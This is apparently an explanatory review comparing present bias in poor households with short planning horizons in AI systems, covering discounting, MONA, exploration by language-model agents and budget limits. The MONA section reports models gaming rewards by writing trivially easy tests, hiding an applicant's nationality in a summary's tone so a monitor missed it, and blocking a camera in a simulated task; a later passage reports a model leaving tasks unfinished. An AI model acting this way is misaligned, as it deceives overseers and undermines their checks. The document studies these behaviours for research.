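In Pakistan, cash seemed to affect present bias more directly. IGC's *Time-inconsistency, liquidity, and the demand for commitment savings products* summarises a study of 530 women with small businesses in Punjab province. Women who received a participation fee at the interview appeared much less present-biased, as did women interviewed after the harvest began. IGC, a research centre that studies economic growth in poor countries, concludes that self-control problems may be far less common than economists believed. The summary does not give the size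 of the effects, and the harvest season changes other things besides how much cash people have.

Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) surveyed low-income Americans at randomly assigned times, either just before or just after payday. People still waiting for their pay chose as if they were more present-biased about money, but not about when to do tedious work. A change in self-control should have affected both kinds of choice, whereas a shortage of cash mainly affects choices about money, because being paid does not make the work less tedious.

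These studies show that a shortage of cash can look like impatience. They do not show that the poor have no present bias, because people who really are present-biased should also seem more patient when they have more cash. Kremer, Rao and Schilbach use a result by Harris and Laibson to explain why. When a present-biased person decides whether to save, the discount factor that matters is

m × βδ + (1 − m) × δ

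where m is the share of any extra cash that the person expects to spend next year. Someone who will be broke next year will spend all of it, so m is 1. With β = 0.8 and δ = 0.95, this person discounts next year by 0.76. Someone who will be comfortable might spend only a tenth of it and discounts next year by 0.93. Saving is more attractive to that person because next year's self will keep most of the money for later instead of spending it at once. Two people with exactly the same preferences can therefore look very different if one is poor.

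### If returns are so high, why not save?

Economists who favour present bias have a strong argument against lack of credit as the explanation. A patient person who cannot borrow can still save, and when returns are high, saving soon makes up for the missing credit. This is the Euler equation puzzle, introduced in the first section as the question of why poor households do not grow rich.

Fruit sellers in Chennai, India, often borrow their working capital at 5 percent a day. Suppose a seller borrows 1,000 rupees every morning and repays 1,050 every evening. If she spends 10 rupees a day less and uses that money and the interest she saves to borrow less each morning, she will be out of debt in 37 days. After that she will be 50 rupees a day better off. When Karlan and colleagues paid off the debts of randomly chosen sellers, most were borrowing again within six weeks. One to two years later,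 they were as likely to be in debt as sellers who had received no help.

Other returns are also hard to reconcile with patience. Kremer, Rao and Schilbach cite estimates of 55 to 63 percent a year for small businesses in Sri Lanka. They also cite estimates from a Kenyan study that the median shop could have earned well over 100 percent a year by buying enough stock to get wholesalers' discounts. Some of those shopkeepers kept money in savings accounts that paid a few percent. The three economists then consider what besides impatience might stop people from saving and investing.

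Relatives may discourage investment by claiming a share of any visible success. In an experiment in Kenya, Jakiela and Ozier found that women gave up the equivalent of a 4 percent tax to hide an investment from their relatives, while men gave up nothing. A tax of that size would reduce the 150 rupees from an investment of 100 to 144, and a patient person would still invest. Relatives would also struggle to notice a few more tins on a shelf. Family pressure can explain why someone prefers a locked savings account, but it seems too weak to explain why people pass up returns of 50 percent or more.

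Shocks are a better explanation, but a patient family should rebuild its savings after each one. Spending also moves with predictable changes in income, which insurance would not help with. Farmers eat less in the months before each harvest, and many sell grain when it is cheap and buy it back when it is expensive. In the United States, people who receive food stamps consume 10 to 15 percent fewer calories by the end of the month.

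Celik Katreniak, Khazanov and colleagues (2023), in *Why Not Borrow, Invest, and Escape Poverty?*, give risk a larger role. They point out that investment often raises the chance of success rather than the size of the prize. Suppose someone can buy any chance of winning a dollar at a fair price, so that a 50 percent chance costs 50 cents and certainty costs a dollar. Spending nothing and spending the full dollar are both safe, but anything in between is a gamble, so a cautious person prefers either extreme. If the odds are somewhat better than fair but nobody can buy certainty, a very cautious person will invest nothing and a less cautious one will invest as much as possible.

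In an online experiment with Czech participants, people who disliked risk made more of these all-or-nothing choices when their money bought a better chance of winning than when it bought a larger prize. This could explain why many poor people turn down small business loans. But like the calculations about migrants in Bangladesh, it does not explain why patient people would not save until they could afford the risk.

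Some investments, such as a cow, also cannot be made in small steps. Kremer, Rao and Schilbach point out that a patient household would still save for the cow, even if its savings earned nothing, unless the price was very high compared with its income. Savings clubs, in which members pay into a pot and take turns to receive it, help people buy large items. Fertiliser is sold by the kilogram, so households can buy it in small amounts.

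Present bias can explain several of these facts. It keeps people short of cash, so their spending follows their income, and it makes them look especially impatient when they are poor. It can also explain why the same people own land, which is hard to sell on impulse. But bias of ordinary strength does not fully solve the puzzle. In the first section's calculation, a patient person with a return of 50 percent increased spending by 44 percent a year. With β = 0.8, δ = 0.95 and no spare cash, the figure falls to 14 percent, since 0.76 × 1.5 = 1.14. That would still multiply spending nearly fourteenfold in twenty years. To stop growth, β would have to be 0.7, the bottom of the range of averages that Kremer, Rao and Schilbach consider realistic. At a return of 100 percent, it would have to be 0.53.

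They therefore add other assumptions. One is naivety, which lets people repeatedly put off even an excellent investment. Another is that people may feel losses more strongly than gains. Suppose $2 of fertiliser adds either $6 to the harvest or nothing, with equal chances. The average profit is $1, but a farmer who feels a loss 2.5 times as strongly as a gain, and who considers this purchase on its own, will treat it as an average loss of 50 cents. Direct evidence that loss aversion holds back investment in poor countries is still limited.

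The puzzle may also be smaller than the growth figures suggest, because a high return on the first few dollars need not apply to the next few. In Busia, a second half-teaspoon of fertiliser per plant loses about half of what it costs. A farmer with an acre can therefore invest only about $20 at the high return, earning about $3 to $5 a season. That is a good return but not enough to make anyone rich. A bad month could explain why this farmer doesn't make a single cheap purchase more easily than it could explain twenty years without growth.

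The fruit sellers' borrowing is harder to explain without present bias, since they paid the same high interest rate every day and could have stopped borrowing with a very small sacrifice. But even after researchers paid off their debts, the sellers had no protection from the next illness or bad week, which might have sent them back to the moneylender.

### Experiments that can separate the two

One way to separate present bias from a shortage of cash is to compare a loan that people can spend only on the investment with one that they can spend on anything. A patient farmer who lacks cash will buy the pump with either loan. The farmer with β = 0.5 will buy it only with the restricted loan. This farmer values the pump on credit at +37.9, but values borrowing 100 for a feast at +50, because the feast is worth 100 today and the farmer values the repayment at only 50 today.

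The Bangladeshi loans came close to this design. Those that required someone to migrate seemed to work better than unconditional ones, as present bias would predict, although the difference could easily have been chance. Comparing the two kinds of loan can reveal present bias only when the bias is strong or the investment's returns are modest. A farmer with a β of 0.75, for example, would buy the pump with either loan. A hungry family without present bias may also sensibly spend an unrestricted loan on food.

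Researchers can also remove the need for cash and see whether people still put the investment off. The Indian contracts removed most of that need by collecting the fee in advance. A cleaner test would give patients free visits and free medicines, so that only the effort of going remained. If patients planned to go and then stayed away, lack of money could not be the reason. The plans matter because someone who never wanted to go may doubt that the visit is useful.

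Questions about work would help too, because they avoid some of the problems with questions about money, as the payday survey showed. Kremer, Rao and Schilbach report that one study with parallel designs estimated an average β of 0.97 from choices about money and 0.90 from choices about tedious tasks. When researchers do ask about money, Dean and Sautmann recommend also recording people's savings, spending and recent misfortunes. If a person's need for cash changes a lot but their answers stay the same, the answers may reflect real preferences.

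Offers of commitment devices need similar care, because people who are short of cash cannot afford to lock it away, even if their self-control is weak. IGC advises offering these products when money is less tight, such as after the harvest has begun. Researchers could offer the same locked account before and after the harvest to see how much of the low demand came from a lack of cash.

The Kenyan trial could be extended to help separate the two explanations. Researchers could give some farmers, chosen by lottery, a few dollars just before the crop needs fertiliser, then offer fertiliser to all the farmers at the normal price. Patient farmers who had run out of money would buy it, while those in an impatient spell would spend the money on something else. A second lottery could give some farmers the free-delivery offer at harvest. If that offer raised fertiliser purchases but the later cash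 did not, present bias would be the better explanation. If both raised purchases equally, the farmers probably did lack money, as they had said.

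## What would each explanation mean for an AI system with a short horizon?

The explanations should be easier to tell apart in AI systems than in people, although some of them mean something different for AI systems. Economists have to infer a farmer's patience from the farmer's choices, whereas the designers of an AI system choose how much weight it gives to later rewards and can change its budget or its information separately.

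### How a system comes to have a short horizon

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that led to a high total reward. From step t onwards, that total is

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

where R is the reward at each step and γ does the same job as δ does for people. Researchers often treat 1/(1 − γ) as the system's horizon, which gives ten steps at γ = 0.9 and two at γ = 0.5. As *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out, there is always some task that needs a longer horizon than the system has.

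A low discount factor, γ, can give an AI system a short horizon, but this is rarely the cause in language models. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) finds that nearly all frameworks for training them set γ to 1. At γ = 0.95, a success 50 turns away would count for only 8 percent of its value. In *ProCredit* (2026), raising γ from 0.95 to 1 increased agents' scores by about 3 to 13 points, with the largest gain in the largest model.

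Short training episodes have a similar effect. If every episode ends three steps after the system buys the water pump from the first section, the system earns 90 from a purchase that cost 100. Training then discourages buying, however long pumps last. Cutting examples short can have a similar effect when a model learns by imitation. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, found that agents trained on only a short first part of each example tended to stop work too early.

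Designers can also train each action on its immediate reward alone, which amounts to setting γ to 0.

Whether such a system underinvests depends on which discount factor is used to judge its choices. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) separates the discount factor that defines success at a task from the one the system plans with. If the task's is 0.9 and the system's is 0.5, refusing the pump is underinvestment by the task's standard but the best choice by the system's own. Economists have no such outside standard for judging a farmer's choices.

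### Why designers choose myopia

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes training on the immediate step as a safety measure against reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by doing something its designers did not want. Some hacks need several steps, and a human overseer may not notice them.

In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It received one reward for correct tests and another when its program passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which bad programs could pass. An easy test is a kind of investment, because its benefit comes only at the next step. When the researchers trained each step on its own reward, training no longer rewarded this investment, and the model's programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

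In another experiment, a model had to summarize a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decide on the loan from the summary. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at the nationality through the summary's tone, and a monitor did not catch this. The model did not learn to hint at the nationality when it was given myopic training.

A completely myopic system would refuse good investments as well as hacks. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, therefore adds a second reward. The system chooses the action that maximises

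r^I + r^A

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. For the pump, r^I is −100. An overseer who knows what it pays and uses a γ of 0.9 sets r^A at 175.9, and the system buys. An overseer who thinks it pays 10 a step sets r^A at 58.6, and the system refuses. Better information must therefore go to the overseer, since the system no longer looks ahead.

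Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way acts optimally if the approval equals what the best possible strategy would go on to earn. Real overseers know too little to set approval that accurately. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback only for future systems whose plans people cannot check. They do not recommend MONA for today's systems, because developers can usually still detect and fix their hacks.

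Good approval is also hard to produce automatically. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied a small simulated world where an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and push in two. The agent hacked in 91.5 percent of runs under ordinary training and in none under MONA with perfect approval. When a trained classifier supplied the approval, the agent in the best version still never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under perfect approval. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, whereas the original experiment used about a million, so the agent may have had too little training.

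### The pump with an AI buyer

Suppose the pump again costs 100 and pays 30 a step for ten steps.

| System | Value it puts on the pump | Result | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, estimates the payoff at 10 | 58.6 | Refuses | The true payoff, which raises the value to 175.9 |
| γ = 0.5, knows the payoff is 30 | 30.0 | Refuses | A γ above about 0.785 |
| No discounting, horizon of three steps | 90 | Refuses | One more step, which raises the value to 120 |
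| γ = 0.9, knows the payoff, has a budget of 80 | 175.9 | Cannot buy | A budget of 100 |
| γ = 0, no approval reward | 0 | Refuses | An approval reward above 100 |

If the system with γ = 0.5 had also thought that the payoff was 10, learning the true payoff would raise its valuation from 10.0 to 30.0, and it would still refuse. A researcher who saw no change in its decision might wrongly conclude that its original estimate had been accurate.

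### A budget is not a loan

A limit on steps, computing power or tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) resembles a credit constraint, because it can stop even a patient and well-informed system from investing. Unlike a borrower, however, the system repays nothing when designers raise its token limit, and each token costs as much as before.

This makes a larger budget a cleaner test than a loan, which also attracts impatient farmers by postponing the cost. With a larger budget, the patient system would buy the pump, but the system with γ = 0.5 would not, because it would still have to give up 100 now for something it values at 30. The test would lose this advantage if designers let that system pay in instalments. At 16.3 a step, the yearly cost of the first section's loan, the system would keep 13.7 at every step and would buy at any γ above 0.

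Raising a limit can also show that the limit was not the problem. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro made 13.77 searches on average with a limit of 30, and 14.24 with a limit of 100. Agents may also misjudge what their budget allows. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to predict how much more of their budget a task would take, and found that the stronger agents were often not much better at this.

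### Low estimates of later value

Many training methods use a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward the system will earn from a given point onwards. These estimates are the closest equivalent of a perceived return. Researchers can check them by running the system many times from the same point and averaging the reward it earns. This check is far more reliable than comparing a boy's expected pay with a household survey.

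Critics for language models do badly on such checks. *VinePPO* (2024) reports that critics were barely better than chance at ranking possible next steps in a solution. *Hista and Numca* (2026) reports that critics' estimates regularly collapse to a simple baseline that gives no useful information about the step being evaluated. Many of the Dominican boys similarly expected secondary school to add nothing to their pay.

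The analogy does not extend to the remedy. If a system plans with an explicit model of its surroundings, designers can replace the 10 in that model with 30. But a critic of this kind shapes the system's habits during training and is usually not used afterwards. A system that learned to refuse pumps because of a bad critic may therefore keep refusing them even when a user states the correct payoff.

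### Risk matters only if designers make it matter

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, so a pump with an even chance of yielding 60 a step or nothing is worth 175.9 at γ = 0.9, the same as one that always yields 30. The system does not have to feed a family, so it avoids risk only if its designers penalise variation in reward or irreversible failures.

Suppose designers score a choice by subtracting λ times the standard deviation from the average gain. The risky pump gains 75.9 on average, with a standard deviation of 175.9, so the system refuses to buy it if λ is above 0.43. Designers can provide a kind of insurance by judging the system on its average result over many independent pumps. With 25 pumps, the standard deviation of the average falls to about 35, and the system buys them unless λ is above 2.16.

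Penalties for risk can also keep a system from learning. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an agent in a maze with a short, dangerous path to the target and a long, safe one. The agent learned only from the worst 5 percent of its runs. It soon stopped taking the short path, and at one stage it reached the target by the long path in up to half of its runs. But by then it had stayed put in nearly all of the worst 5 percent, so it learned nothing from the successes and ended up staying where it was. The researchers solved the problem by starting with a weaker aversion to risk and strengthening it gradually.

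### Impatience without broken plans

A low γ corresponds to ordinary impatience, not to present bias. A system with γ = 0.5 refuses the pump now and also plans to refuse it at the next step, so it never breaks a plan, and a commitment device would not help.

Lattimore and Hutter prove in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) that if the weight on a reward depends only on how far away it is, plans stay consistent only when that weight shrinks by the same factor at every step. A fixed end date, after which no reward counts, also keeps plans consistent, but a horizon that moves forward with the system does not.

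In their example, an agent can collect a reward now or wait for a slightly larger one. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that counts only the current step and the next one plans to collect 2/3 at the second step. When that step comes, it sees 3/4 one step ahead and waits again. The same thing happens at every step, so it never collects anything. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 collects 3/4 at the third step.

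The first agent procrastinates, much like the farmers who kept putting off their fertiliser, but it gives the current step and the next one equal weight, so the cause isn't that it overvalues the present. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead and seldom have serious problems of this kind, presumably because few games have rewards like these.

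### A myopic system does not pay to learn

Information usually costs something now and pays off later, so it is an investment too. Suppose a system thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the pump pays 30 a step, and that otherwise it pays 10. The average is 15, which is worth only 87.9 at γ = 0.9, so the system would not buy without knowing more. A test costs 5 and reveals the true payoff one step later. At γ = 0.9, the test is worth

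0.9 × ¼ × (175.9 − 100) − 5 = 12.1

and the system pays for it. At γ = 0.5 it does not, because it would refuse the pump whatever the test showed.

A γ of 0.8 is the most misleading case. A system with this γ values a pump that pays 30 at 107.1, so it would buy the pump if it knew the payoff. But the chance to find out is worth only 0.8 × ¼ × 7.1 = 1.4, which is less than the test costs, so the system lacks the information because its horizon is too short. If an experiment gave it the information for free, it would invest, and researchers might conclude that the problem had been missing information rather than a short horizon. People could also lack information because of a short horizon, since an impatient family has less reason to find out what schooling pays.

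A system that never gives up immediate reward to learn can keep choosing the worse option forever. Suppose one option succeeds 80 percent of the time and another 50 percent, and a system tries each once and then always picks the one with the better record. There is a 10 percent chance that the better option fails on its trial while the worse one succeeds, in which case the system never goes back to the better option. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) prove in *Bandit Social Learning* that such failures are common among decision-makers who ignore the value of exploration.

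A slightly longer horizon may not produce enough exploration. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models a series of users who each make several choices and see all earlier results. Each user explores a little for their own benefit, but for any fixed number of choices per user there is still a chance that everyone settles on the worse option. Language models seem to explore less when trained with a lower γ. *Learning to Explore* (2026) reports that such agents took fewer steps before committing to an answer, although those with γ close to 1 explored too much.

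Short-horizon systems can still learn by accident. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a language model on repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs. Even when training gave no weight to later rounds, the model varied its early choices and did about as well as when later rounds counted. They think its uncertain estimates made those choices nearly random. The short horizon did more harm in a maze-like task, where finding a better route took many steps. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is play with full knowledge, the model scored 0.41, compared with 0.67 when later rounds counted.

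### When a short horizon is the better choice

Poor information can also justify a shorter horizon. A system that plans with a model of its surroundings has to estimate that model from experience, and the model's errors accumulate with each predicted step. If each step has a 95 percent chance of being right, a three-step prediction is right 86 percent of the time and a twenty-step prediction 36 percent.

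Jiang and colleagues explain the problem as overfitting, which means mistaking chance patterns in a small amount of data for real ones. At γ = 0 the system takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors about what happens later cannot mislead it. As γ rises, more strategies could look best, depending on what the system infers from the data about later steps, and a bad strategy is more likely to look good by luck. With ten situations and two actions in each, there are 1,024 possible strategies, and at a high enough γ at least 256 of them could look best.

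They prove that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the loss from planning with γ when the true discount factor is γ* is no more than

R_max (γ* − γ) / [(1 − γ*)(1 − γ)] + [2R_max / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SAN/ε) / 2n]

R_max is the largest possible reward in one step, S is the number of situations, A the number of actions, N the number of strategies that could look best at γ, and n the number of times the system has observed each action in each situation. The first term is the loss from being short-sighted, which falls as γ rises. The second is the loss from inaccurate estimates, which rises with γ and falls with more data.

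The formula is too loose for designers to use it to choose γ. With γ* = 0.99, no strategy can lose more than 100 times R_max, and at γ = 0.5 the first term alone is 98 times R_max. The formula does show why the best γ may lie in the middle. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the first term only to 90 times R_max but makes the second at least 25 times larger.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with a true γ of 0.99. They gave the system between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour to learn from. On average, the best γ for planning stayed below about 0.65 and rose with more data. They also found that an intermediate depth worked best in a program that plans by simulating possible futures, and that the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

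Later work supports the result and clarifies when it applies. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show that for several learning methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding an explicit penalty against overfitting. How much lowering γ helps depends on the amount and kind of data. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, find that a short horizon may be especially useful when a system observes only part of its situation, and that it does little harm when actions barely affect what happens next.

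*HaM-World* (2026) tested a planner that uses a learned model to control simulated machines. On all four tasks, the planner did best when it looked 6 to 14 steps ahead. At 20 steps, its results on three of the tasks were 9 to 86 percent worse than at its usual six. The best horizon can also vary within a task, and *AdaGamma* (2026) describes a method that adjusts γ to the system's current situation.

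More data can help show why a horizon is short. If designers shortened it because the model was poor, the best γ should rise as the model improves. If they shortened it to prevent reward hacking, as in MONA, a better model gives them no reason to lengthen it. In either case, the system will not lengthen its own horizon. If designers set γ at 0.5 because of poor estimates and then learn that the pump pays 30, they have to both correct the estimate and raise γ before the system will buy the pump.

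## Why do language-model agents gather too little information?

Language-model agents often settle on the first decent option they find and miss better ones. A short horizon would explain this, but it needs experimental evidence, because most designers did not intend to make these agents myopic and usually trained them without discounting later rewards. The agents may instead have too small a budget, misjudge their budget, lack skill at exploring, or fail to act on what they have worked out.

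A simple game shows how a short horizon would make an agent explore too little. In each of 50 rounds, the agent presses one of ten buttons. Suppose each button gives a fixed reward, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the best one tried so far gives 0.8. An untried button gives 0.5 on average, so trying it gives up 0.3 this round on average. It has a one-in-five chance of being better, by 0.1 on average, which adds an expected 0.02 to every later round. Trying it therefore raises the expected total reward if more than 15 rounds remain afterwards. But an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 gives all later rounds combined at most nine times the weight of the current one, so it would keep pressing the old button.

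Even a patient agent should stop trying new buttons at some point, so unpressed buttons alone do not prove that an agent explores too little. If the best button so far gives a reward of 0.9, trying a new one is worthwhile only if more than 80 rounds will follow.

### Working out the right choice and making another

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, on a version of this game with noisy rewards. With ten buttons, the smallest model (2 billion parameters) tried 40 percent of them on average, and the two larger ones (9 and 27 billion) tried 65 percent. They tried hardly any new buttons after the tenth round.

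The researchers also asked the largest model to write out a standard algorithm for the game, calculate its scores and press the button with the highest score. In the version they used for training, a button's score is

average reward + √(1/n)

where n is the number of times the agent has pressed it. Untried buttons have an infinite score, so the algorithm tries each one once.

The model identified the right button 87 percent of the time. When it did, it pressed that button in only 21 percent of cases and pressed the best button it had already tried in 58 percent (64 percent according to the paper's introduction). An impatient agent might behave this way, calculating what the algorithm recommends and then taking the larger immediate reward. An agent that calculates correctly and then loses track of the result might also behave this way.

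Schmied and colleagues tried several remedies.

| Remedy | Result | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning before each choice | Share of ten buttons tried rose from 25% to 40–65% | Reasoning could help with patience or with calculation |
| Reinforcement learning on 50-round games | Smallest model tried 12 percentage points more of the buttons | Training could teach patience or skill |
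| The same training with an extra reward of 1 for each new button | Share tried rose from 50% to 70% | Exploring now pays at once, so even an impatient agent would do it |
| Pressing every button once at the start | Largest model almost matched the algorithm | The model can use information, but may not want to pay for it |
| Imitating games that the algorithm played | Smallest model matched the algorithm | Imitation can work whatever caused the problem |
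| Up to 512 tokens per choice in training instead of 256 | Smallest model did as well as the trained 9-billion model | More tokens help calculation but also allow longer plans |

Two other results count against a fixed short horizon. When the researchers labelled the ten options with numbers instead of colours, the largest model tried almost 90 percent of them, up from 65 percent. The number of rounds was the same, so the model was probably not looking further ahead. It may just have gone through the numbered options in order. The smallest model tended to repeat whichever option appeared most often in the record, even if its rewards were low, which looks more like copying than impatience.

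With twenty buttons, the two larger models lost less reward over 50 rounds than the algorithm did. Schmied and colleagues call this an artefact of the short game. But the instructions gave the number of rounds and set the goal of maximising total reward, so trying fewer buttons was partly the right choice.

### When the information is already there

Agents can also fail when they have nothing left to find out. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a grid that it could see in full. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the agent's situation from the model's internal activity. Before the model began to reason, the probes were always right about whether the agent had the key and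 whether the door was open, even in situations that were not in their training data. Their predictions of the agent's position were exactly right only 35 percent of the time, but nearly always within one square.

Okcu and colleagues then estimated from the agent's own choices how much it valued each situation. They defined the belief-action gap as

R = (expected value of the best action) − (expected value of the chosen action)

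where both expectations average over the situations that the probes considered possible. The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Reasoning therefore made the agent's choices more consistent, even though the probes became less accurate afterwards.

The estimated values should already reflect any preference for quick rewards, so a short horizon alone would not create a gap. But these estimates predicted only 45 percent of the agent's choices in new situations, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four directions. Part of the gap may therefore be measurement error.

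Asking the model directly about the grid gave similar results. Its preferred move changed 682 times while it reasoned, but an answer about the grid switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved into it anyway.

Okcu and colleagues could change the agent's choice by adding a sentence to its written reasoning that said its second-choice move was correct. The agent always switched if it had given its first choice a probability below 70 percent, and it switched in 62.5 percent of cases even when that probability was above 95 percent. Targeted edits to the agent's internal activity did no better than random ones. The researchers caution that their measurements can show that information was available and unused, but cannot by themselves identify the cause of each failure.

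### Asking bad questions

An agent may be willing to gather information but bad at it. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, 2025) tested this with a version of Battleship. A player looks for four hidden ships on an 8-by-8 board, and can take up to 40 shots and ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions of a partner who can see the ships. The researchers compared 42 people with Llama-4-Scout, GPT-4o and GPT-5.

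A question is most useful when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If the partner answers wrongly with probability ε, the expected information in the answer, measured in bits, is

H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε), with H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

where p is the chance that the true answer is yes. At ε = 0.1, a question with p = 0.5 provides 0.53 bits and one with p = 0.1 provides only 0.21. People averaged 0.35 bits per question, GPT-4o 0.30 and Llama-4-Scout 0.24. About 18 percent of Llama's questions told it nothing new, compared with 3 percent of people's. GPT-5 matched or beat the average person.

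A short horizon does not explain these bad questions well. The weaker models used 14 or 15 of their questions in a typical game, while people and GPT-5 asked about eight, and Llama asked most of its questions before it started shooting. But questions did not use up shots, so the game does not show whether the weaker models would have given up shots to get information.

Grand and colleagues then added programs that simulated many possible boards. One chose the most informative of up to ten questions that the model suggested, and another chose the square most likely to contain a ship. A third decided when to ask, by looking one step ahead. It asked a question if

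0.95 × (chance of a hit after the answer) > (chance of a hit now)

For example, it would ask a question if the answer raised the chance from 40 to 50 percent, since 0.95 × 50 is 47.5, which is more than 40. The score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found.

| Help from the programs | Llama: bits per question | Llama: score | GPT-4o: bits per question | GPT-4o: score |
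|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Questions | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Shots | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Questions and shots | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Questions, shots and when to ask | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.78 |

Better questions alone hardly raised the scores, because the weaker models could not use the answers to choose good shots. A program that asked no questions and always fired at the square most likely to be a hit scored 0.61, about the same as people. Looking one step ahead is the change most relevant to a short horizon, and it added only 0.02 to 0.03, although there was less room for improvement by then. GPT-5 scored 0.72 without help, and the programs for choosing questions and shots did not improve its score significantly.

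Lack of skill therefore explains much of the failure in the two weaker models. But the programs also supplied an accurate way to generate every kind of board that could occur, which the models may not have had. Designers would seldom have such a method outside a board game.

### More steps, same mistakes

If agents explore too little because their query budgets are small, larger budgets should help. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei et al., 2026) tested this with three search tasks. In each, an agent can make a fixed number of queries, and its score is the best result it finds. One task closely resembles an investment decision. The agent explores a tree whose "trap" branches give high scores at first and then level off, while the good branches start low and keep rising.

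With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 reached 58 percent of the maximum reward with 36 queries, 63 percent with 48 and 77 percent with 60. A program of a few lines that chose branches partly at random reached 94 to 97 percent. When the task was to find the highest point on a hidden curve, GPT-5's score fell from 85 to 72 percent as its budget rose from 36 queries to 48. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. With 48 queries, the smaller GPT-5-mini scored 77 percent on the curve task with minimal reasoning and 58 percent with more.

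The researchers then split the 48 queries into four separate runs of 12 and kept the best result. GPT-5's score on the tree rose from 63 to 94 percent, but its scores on the other two tasks changed little. A single long run could have made the same queries, so the query budget did not cause the agent's lower score on the tree.

JafariRaviz and colleagues show that splitting a query budget into shorter runs helps when extra queries add little to a single run's chance of success and that chance is low. Suppose a run of 48 queries succeeds 20 percent of the time and a run of 24 succeeds 14 percent. The chance that at least one of two 24-query runs succeeds is 1 − 0.86², or 26 percent.

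The shorter runs also left each agent less time to benefit from exploring, so a longer horizon cannot explain the gain. But restarting would help any agent that commits too early, including an impatient one.

Summaries also helped Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When the researchers replaced the record of its actions with an organised summary every eight queries, its score on the curve rose from 33 to 62 percent. The summary contained no new facts, but it highlighted unexplored stretches and included a question about whether the agent was stuck, so either the clearer record or these hints could have caused the improvement.

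Whether an agent knows its remaining budget can also matter. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had no running count of its remaining searches, used them all on direct attempts and still answered wrongly. When the researchers displayed the count, the agent adapted its plans and did better overall. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses a similar prompt, which reports the remaining tokens after every step and requires the agent to state how many it will spend on the next.

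Some agents use too many tokens rather than too few. Lin and colleagues found that stopping early would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens agents used on failed tasks.

### Stopping early because space seems short

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished because it underestimated how much space remained in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. Cognition, a company that builds coding agents, found that the model's estimates of its remaining tokens were precise but consistently too low (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*).

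Cognition then switched on a million-token window but still capped use at 200,000 tokens, and the model no longer stopped early. Since the usable budget had not grown, this is good evidence that the early stopping came from a mistaken belief about the budget rather than a real shortage or a general disregard for later rewards. But Nolan does not report how often the model had stopped early, and the million-token mode may have differed in other ways.

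Anthropic also saw Sonnet 4.5 wrap up early. Summarising earlier parts of the conversation did not fully solve the problem, but handing the work to a fresh agent with written notes did. A fresh start both frees up space in the context window and removes the clutter of a long history, so this fix does not show which change helped. Claude Opus 4.5, released two months after Sonnet 4.5, mostly did not wrap up early, and Anthropic's engineers no longer needed the fresh starts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites this as an example of how assumptions about a model's limits go out of date. The results for Gemma 2, GPT-4o and GPT-5 may likewise not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

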